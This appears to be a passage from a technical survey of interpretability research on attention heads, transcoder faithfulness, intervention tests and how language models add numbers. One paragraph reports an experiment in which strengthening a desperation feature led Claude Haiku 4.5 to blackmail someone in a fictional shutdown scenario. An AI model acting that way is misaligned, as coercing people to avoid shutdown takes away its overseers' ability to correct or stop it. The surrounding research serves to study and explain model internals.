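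For prompts such as "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, activating a feature for plausible properties that led to "Yes". Another set did so when they clashed, activating a feature for discordant statements that led to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

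Similar features at "banana" fed into these two outcomes, so a graph without heads would do little to explain why the answers differed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side shifted attention from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer changed to "No".

The same heads helped check "18+5=23". They appeared to use features for numbers that go up in steps of 5, and again there was no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first.

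### Behaviours spread over several heads

Studying one head at a time could miss behaviours that only a group of heads produces. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that models spread attention behaviours over several heads, as they may spread concepts over neurons.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer, with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one token and writes its output to other tokens through a fixed mix of the layer's existing attention patterns. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

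A mix of heads can always imitate a single head, so the restricted version was unlikely to perform better, but the gap was large. In a separate experiment, a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on heads from layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two trained separately, which suggested that some behaviours also span layers.

The evidence for attention superposition is indirect. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspect that it exists but have no confirmed example in a real language model. A confirmed example would require a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

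### One head on all kinds of text

HeadVis is an interactive tool for seeing what an attention head does across a large sample of text. Luger and colleagues used it to study heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general.

Luger and colleagues re-examined one of the attention heads that select multiple-choice answers and found that none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head played a similar role in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers, in each case attending to something the model had marked as relevant and copying it. They think this is probably one general behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples and can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

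Another head does several unrelated things. Earlier research had found that it helps the model track the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this limit in the head's attention patterns or in QK attributions on individual examples.

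An attention head with several behaviours need not involve superposition, because it can write each behaviour in a different direction. A neuron with several meanings always writes in the same direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish those meanings.

Induction is also broader than copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matched the "ee" sound, and its OV circuit copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

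The tokens a head attends to can be misleading about what it does. Controlled tests of a head that seemed to link places with people suggested that it does something else. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and claiming that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any city in that country.

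In real text, the same head attended from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. However, many passages that activated this head did not clearly fit the pattern.

By June 2026, people could use HeadVis to explore more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

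### Learned replacements for attention

Researchers have also tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers. The main designs differ in where their attention patterns come from:

| Replacement | Source of the attention patterns |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | None: it reads only what the heads have already written |
| Multi-token transcoder | Fixed mixes of the original heads' patterns |
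| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | Newly learned QK circuits, each shared by a group of features |
| Query-key transcoders | Sparse features that reconstruct the heads' queries and keys |

Only the last two can help explain where a head attends. Jermyn and colleagues added the first design to attribution graphs and found it less useful than they had hoped, because a reader could often guess the new features from the old graph.

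In Lorsa, each small head writes in a single direction. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that performance dropped when the QK circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so matching queries to keys seems to need many dimensions even when the output needs only one. Luger and colleagues point out that single-direction outputs split an induction head that can copy almost anything across many features, although it may be easier to understand as one behaviour.

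The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention features appear as nodes, and selecting one shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attended.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the quadratic growth in pairs by matching each query feature with exactly one key feature. They struggled to reproduce the original attention patterns with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, and adding more did not help.

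Query-key transcoders keep all the pairs but make the lists of features shorter. In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described replacing every layer of GPT-2 with three sets of transcoders, for queries and keys, for values and for the MLP layers. The reconstructed score for a head is

$$\hat{s}(q,k) = \frac{\hat{q} \cdot \hat{k}}{8}$$

where $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{k}$ are each a bias plus a sum of active features. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, which leaves roughly 100 to 400 pairs to inspect for each head and pair of positions. The later layers need more features than the early ones.

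Researchers can also look for structure in the queries and keys without training a replacement. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few readable subspaces. A head's score is high when a query and a key align within these subspaces. Researchers can also train the model itself to attend sparsely. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that, after this training, explaining 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2.

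A learned replacement may reproduce the original model's attention pattern through a different mechanism. Luger and colleagues prefer units that still look roughly like attention heads, because an arbitrary decomposition of the layer makes it harder to tell whether the mechanism is the same.

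## Testing a graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may reach the original model's output by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different methods. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the original model's internal steps as well as its output.

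Ameisen and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original model's, which would only become apparent on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the CLT reproduce every MLP layer's output instead of only the model's final output. There is some support for the second choice. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained only to preserve a model's output, which learned different features in each training run and sent information along different routes.

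Some researchers nevertheless treat matching outputs as evidence about circuits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model. But transcoders could produce the same tokens by different steps and so hide a circuit that exists in the original.

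### Predict, intervene, compare

Researchers can instead use the graph to predict the effect of an intervention, then carry it out in the original model. Suppose a graph for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Texas" features through "say Austin" features to the "Austin" logit. Suppressing the "Texas" features should then weaken "say Austin" and lower the "Austin" logit, but have little effect on the "capital" features. Researchers can also inject features that were not active, such as "California" features in place of the "Texas" ones.

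The test uses features from the transcoder but measures the result in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this makes the test somewhat independent of the transcoder. If the transcoder misrepresented the original computation, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear.

Interventions can also test how the paths in a graph interact. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", separate paths lead from "Michael Jordan" and "sport" to "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the "basketball" logit but had much less effect on the other group. This is what they would expect if the paths run in parallel. If the "sport" features had depended on the "Michael Jordan" features, suppressing the "Michael Jordan" features should have weakened the "sport" features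 too.

### Constrained patching

Changing a CLT feature is awkward because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of layer 3's output may be a response to layer 2. If researchers subtract the feature's contribution from both layers as the model runs, layer 3's output changes both in response to layer 2 and through the direct subtraction, which can count the same effect twice.

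Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. **Record.** Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. **Choose.** Pick a feature $s$, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activation, and a range of layers to patch.
3. **Patch.** In each layer $\ell$ of the range, replace the saved MLP output $y^\ell$ with
$$\tilde{y}^{\,\ell} = y^\ell + (M-1)\, a_s\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$
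where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer.
4. **Run.** Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, let the later layers compute theirs as usual, and measure the later features and the output. The attention patterns stay as recorded.

Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting $M$ to −1 reverses it. If the feature has an activation of 2, reversing it adds −4 times its decoder vector to each patched layer's output.

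In constrained patching, no MLP layer inside the patched range can respond to the change, which prevents double counting. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond. However, those responses come from the transcoder, and errors build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

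### Effects that the method guarantees

The drawback of constrained patching is that it confirms some edges automatically. With the attention patterns frozen, the patch reaches a later feature $t$ through the same linear routes that researchers used to compute the edge $A_{s \to t}$. If the patched range ends at the layer where $t$ reads the residual stream, the input to $t$ changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\, A_{s \to t}$$

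If an edge has a weight of 0.7, removing its source lowers the target's input by 0.7, regardless of how the MLP layers in between would have responded. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are guaranteed in this case and "nearly forced" in others.

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of a token. When researchers suppress A, the drop in B is weak evidence for the graph. The changes in C and in the token's logit are stronger evidence, because the original model's layers have to produce them. The change in the logit is the strongest, since researchers can measure it without the transcoder. These later changes are stronger evidence only if the patched range ends early enough. If it covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed in advance, and even the change in the logit would follow from the edges.

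The effect of a patch therefore depends on the range of layers it covers. In the acronym example, most of the influence of "Analytics" on "DAG" passes through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say _A". A patch that extends over those layers stops these features from responding, so its effect on the output should shrink. For each group of features they suppressed, Ameisen and colleagues ended the patch at whichever layer reduced the "DAG" logit most. This makes an effect easier to find, but the result is less convincing as confirmation of the graph than if they had chosen the range beforehand.

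With that procedure, reversing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial. The features for "say DA_" weakened when the researchers reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph implied. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. The researchers attribute the difference partly to group size, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six.

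In their intervention experiments, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and to inject new features at activations well above their usual levels. They suspect they needed such large changes because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Strong interventions may also push the model into states it never encounters otherwise. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model's training prepared it for. Training is unlikely to have prepared a model for having a feature multiplied by −5.

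Freezing the attention patterns also limits what these tests can show. If suppressing a feature would normally make a head attend to different tokens, the intervention omits that effect, just as the graph does.

### How accurate the predictions are

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well graphs predict the effects of removing features. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which includes indirect paths, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

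Another test measured how much removing one feature changed the activations of later ones, patching the feature's own layer and the next two. Across the 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the feature pairs in the same order.

This is good evidence that graphs pick out the important connections, but a Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so the predicted sizes could still be wrong. The researchers ignored the signs of the effects, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from inhibition. Some pairs were also connected by direct edges that the patch nearly guarantees, which probably raises the correlation.

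A more demanding test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models at a single token position, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. The changes they tested included random directions, the directions that most strongly activate a feature, and changes to features in earlier layers. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 means they are identical. More detailed results for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model showed cosine similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8.

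Suppose the original model's response is (1, 0) and the replacement's is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.8 and the squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.4$, both matching the reported figures. In this example, the replacement's response is the same size as the original's but points about 37 degrees away from it.

Agreement gets worse with every further layer. The direction of the response drifts gradually, while its size can become completely wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause this. In the original model, the denominators change with the size of the residual stream, so they can dampen a disturbance that keeps growing in the replacement model.

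Frozen errors are another likely source of disagreement. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 2.0 and the transcoder reconstructs 1.7, so the error is 0.3. After an intervention, the real layer might output 1.0 and the transcoder 0.5. The local replacement model still adds 0.3, which gives 0.8. This model matched the original exactly before the intervention, but it predicts a drop of 1.2 when the real drop is 1.0.

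Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had cosines similar to those of CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but with the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers. Neither type is clearly more faithful on this test.

The case studies can succeed despite the poor agreement many layers later because they use a much less demanding test. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, choose the layers where the effect is greatest, and check whether the result goes in the expected direction. This can support a claim such as "these features promote Austin", even if the graph can't predict how much the logit will change.

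### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

CLT graphs have shorter paths partly because they merge repeated features, which is what researchers want. But in the Copenhagen example, the CLT graph may also have left out a real interaction between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if it did, the CLT is unfaithful in this case.

Nobody knows the true steps a real language model takes, so *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tiny model whose steps the researchers set by hand. The model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1. Its output should be 1 if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, and 0 otherwise.

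The model has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer checks each pair:

$$e = \operatorname{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \operatorname{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \operatorname{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \operatorname{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \operatorname{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Three of the 16 possible inputs show how this works:

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | $i$ |
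|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of the two layers perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real layer does. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used no second-layer features. Eight features in its first layer read the inputs and wrote the outputs of both layers. Its graph would therefore show the inputs leading to $i$ in one step, although the model takes two.

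It can do this because the answer doesn't require an intermediate step. For example, this formula works directly from the inputs:

$$\begin{aligned} i = {} & \operatorname{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \operatorname{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ & + \operatorname{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \operatorname{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

Each term detects one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1. The formula also matches the original model for fractional inputs between −1 and 1, so testing more inputs in that range would not reveal the missing step.

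The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Suppose a first-layer feature with an activation of 1 has a decoder vector of length 1 for its own layer. Adding another of length 1 for the second layer raises the joined length from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Using a separate second-layer feature instead would bring the total to 2. The tanh in the penalty can increase this advantage. Once it has levelled off, a longer decoder adds almost nothing to the penalty, while another active feature adds as much as the first.

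The researchers propose penalising each decoder vector separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers. The second change would also reduce the compute needed for training, but it could bring back some of the repetition that CLTs remove.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained PLTs had about the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all of a CLT's direct contributions to the predicted token came from its first two layers, while the PLTs' contributions were spread over the whole model. Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that had correctly merged repeated features would also place more features in early layers.

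The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same output. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from the words before it. In the PLT graph, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead, and these features had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to them in the CLT graph, where the prediction looked like pure memorisation. They say they can't be certain which explanation is correct.

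### Whether checking afterwards is enough

Ameisen and colleagues knew that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have a different causal structure from the original model. But CLTs produce shorter graphs, which are easier to read, and researchers can check the graphs afterwards with interventions. These are reasonable arguments for using CLTs to generate hypotheses, although the usual checks can fail to reveal that a graph has skipped a step.

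Suppose the inputs to the Boolean model are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and one CLT feature writes $e$, $g$ and $i$. The CLT's graph has a direct edge from this feature to $i$, so it predicts that suppressing the feature will lower $i$ from 1 to 0. To test this, a researcher removes the feature's contribution from the first layer's output. This sets $e$ and $g$ to 0, so the original second layer computes $i = \operatorname{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$. The prediction is correct even though the direct edge is wrong.

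A different intervention exposes the mistake. If the researcher stops $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from reaching the second layer, the original model's $i$ falls to 0. The CLT still gives 1, because it calculates $i$ directly from the inputs. In a language model, however, a researcher has to suspect an intermediate step before blocking it. They may find possible steps in a PLT graph of the same prompt.

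A graph that skips a step can still correctly show which words in the prompt mattered, but it is more misleading if researchers want to know whether the model reasoned through an intermediate step or recited a memorised answer. If a CLT graph for the Dallas prompt contains "Texas" features and replacing them changes the answer to "Sacramento", the shortcut problem gives little reason to doubt that "Texas" matters. A graph without "Texas" features is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

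### Predicting which features steer the model

Suppressing a feature may have no effect, even when the feature is active and has a sensible label. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two CLT features that were active on a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

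Their connections to later features explained the difference. The feature that mattered connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connected to features for the codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

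They then tested whether such connections help to predict the effects of interventions. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score was

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

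so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens, which suggests that the CLT's connections contain causal information that ordinary labels lack. But a score of 0.355 in a group of four means the correct feature ranked about 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The researchers call the problem "far from solved", and ten groups are too few to estimate the benefit's general size.

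They also applied the approach to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

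### Prompts where errors dominate

An intervention can only test a hypothesis that the graph provides, and some graphs provide almost none. The clearest example is the graph for the scrambled request for password-stealing software. Researchers could suppress the refusal features to see whether they cause the refusal, but the graph has almost no readable features that they could test as the cause of the refusal features' activation.

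Researchers can't ignore the errors. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work on circuits built from SAE features, in which Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream and the model's performance fell severely. The readable part of the circuit depended on computation that the features didn't capture.

Larger transcoders may not solve the problem. In a study of SAEs that the survey also covers, Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error on each token fairly well from the model's activations. Larger SAEs tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If transcoders behave similarly, adding features will reduce the average error but may leave difficult prompts unexplained.

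Researchers can still use activation patching on these prompts because it doesn't need readable features. For instance, they could replace activations on the scrambled words with activations from a harmless request. This could show where the model detects the danger, but not which concepts it uses.

### The lack of independent audits

The team that developed CLT attribution graphs made the main measurements of their faithfulness, and other researchers can't repeat those measurements on Anthropic's closed models. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to those for SAEs. The Boolean model shows that a particular failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in language models.

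In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP layers that the transcoders replace. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Two functions can have the same output at a point but different Jacobians, and they then respond differently to even a small intervention.

Most of the agreement with the original Jacobian came from transcoder features that closely match single neurons. The other features agreed poorly and varied more between training runs. In the last third of the layers, features that match neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. The remaining nodes may therefore be less reliable guides to the original model. But a Jacobian only describes small changes to one layer, so this result doesn't show how often whole paths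 in a graph are wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed way to train better transcoders, called Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty when the transcoder's derivatives differ from the original model's. Applying it to each layer of the Boolean model would penalise the CLT's shortcut. When the answer is 1, slightly increasing $e$ at the input to the second layer increases $i$ by the same amount in the original model, but has no effect on $i$ in the CLT.

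## From one prompt to many, with addition as the example

Even a correct attribution graph explains only one output. A graph for "36+59=" doesn't show whether the model takes the same steps for "47+28=". To state a rule that holds across prompts, researchers need to know what each feature does on inputs they haven't traced, and which connections between features don't depend on the prompt.

Addition suits this approach because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues recorded the features active at the "=" token for every pair and plotted each feature on a 100-by-100 grid, with one number along each axis. A feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular final digits as a regular pattern of dots. Each plot completely describes its feature's behaviour on these prompts.

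### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Attention heads copy information about both numbers to the "=" position, where the graph divides into parallel paths.

One path works out the final digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature the researchers labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. This feature then activates features for sums ending in 5. The researchers call it a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

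Another path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate values of the two numbers activate a lookup feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. There is also a path of intermediate precision.

Together, the two results favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The model never carries a 1. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for "95" in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

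### Why a sum takes more than one step

The lookup features are necessary because features for the two numbers can't directly activate a feature for their sum. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second:

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$$

For any four numbers, it follows that

$$h(a,b) + h(c,d) = h(a,d) + h(c,b)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1+4 and 2+3. Suppose its input is 1 in both cases and its threshold is 0. The inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 must then also add up to 2, so at least one of them is positive, and the feature is wrongly active on a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

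The "_6 + _9" feature can satisfy the constraint because swapping the second numbers of 36+59 and 16+29 gives 36+29 and 16+59, where the first number still ends in 6 and the second in 9. A later feature can then respond to any sum ending in 5 by adding up the outputs of "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and similar features.

### Interventions on the two paths

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing each group of features. Reversing the final-digit features of either number suppressed the rest of the final-digit path, including "_6 + _9", but left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate values suppressed the size estimate but left the final-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate.

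The resulting answers are harder to interpret. When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, apparently adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The first intervention alone could have suggested a neat rule that the second contradicts. In both cases, the tens digit stayed at 9 while the final digit changed, as the graph predicts.

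### The same feature in other contexts

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that has no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and the model predicted it would end at minute 45.

The researchers also found the "_6 + _9" feature active in academic citations. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph contained five features from the simple addition graphs, along with features for journals founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. This is stronger evidence of a general rule than the feature's activity alone, because the feature changed the answer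 where nobody had asked for a sum.

A sum can also be an intermediate result. When Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4+5 promote "9" by default. Other features detect the multiplication and help direct the 9 into the next step. The rule "the 4+5 features make the model output 9" would therefore be wrong unless it specified the context.

### Virtual weights for all 10,000 sums

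To describe addition in general, Ameisen and colleagues turned from edges to the virtual weights behind them. The part of a virtual weight that runs through the residual stream alone, without attention heads, is

$$V_{st} = \left( \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell} \right) \cdot e_t$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ and $e_t$ are again the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. This part is the same on every prompt, so researchers can treat it as a global weight. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the same property to read general concept circuits from the weights of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) trained on vision transformers, which process images.

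Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for one of the numbers fed lookup features, which fed features for sums, which in turn fed more precise sum features. For instance, both "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8" fed features for saying a number ending in 5. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

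The formula suits addition partly because most of the computation happens at one token position, after attention heads have copied both numbers there. The formula leaves out connections through attention, so it would describe less of a task that keeps moving information between positions.

### Heuristics or trigonometry

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied addition without transcoders in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They examined individual neurons in four models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. Many such neurons each slightly promote the correct answer.

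In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do arithmetic. An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic the researchers had defined. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. Other heuristics still supported the answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

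Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of heuristics among Haiku's features. They add a description of how these heuristics feed into one another, forming what they call a "graph of heuristics".

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started instead from how models represent numbers. They studied the same 10,000 sums in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and modelled the representation of a number $a$ as a matrix applied to

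$$B(a) = \left[ a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots \right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first entry places the number on a line, and each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, where its position repeats every $T$ numbers. Together they form a generalised helix. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These sum to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, or a final digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

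Patching experiments supported the helix representation. Inserting GPT-J's real activation for the first number into a run with a different first number raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the fitted nine-component helix raised it by up to 7.21. But the researchers couldn't isolate how the model turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, which is the central step of the algorithm.

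The two accounts overlap, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes them as opposing camps. For example, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 implements a heuristic, but its activity also repeats with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues regard their final-digit and approximate features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. However, some of their features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, don't fit that method.

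More recent evidence links the two accounts within one model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could have moved six places round it. When the researchers patched the intermediate result into unrelated addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

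They traced the sum to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the part of the sum with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. So in this model, a small set of neurons appears to build the periodic representation that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

Other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number representations across language models, but finds linearly separable ones only with certain choices of training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser.

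### Interference weights

Virtual weights are much harder to interpret outside a narrow task like addition. In their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest ones for a feature that promotes the names of games. One connected it to a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many others connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

They attribute this to interference weights, which connect features without serving any function in the model. Because the features are in superposition, their directions in the residual stream overlap. A source feature's decoder can therefore have a large dot product with a target's encoder even if the two features are never active together. In a sample of connections from the 18-layer model, checked on about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together.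 Some of these pairs may be active together in other text.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random seed. The weights that helped with the task were similar within each pair, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complex toy model, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding small weights wouldn't separate them. The group developed attribution graphs, which include only features active on the prompt, mainly to avoid interference.

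### Correcting weights with co-activation

One remedy is to give more importance to connections between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

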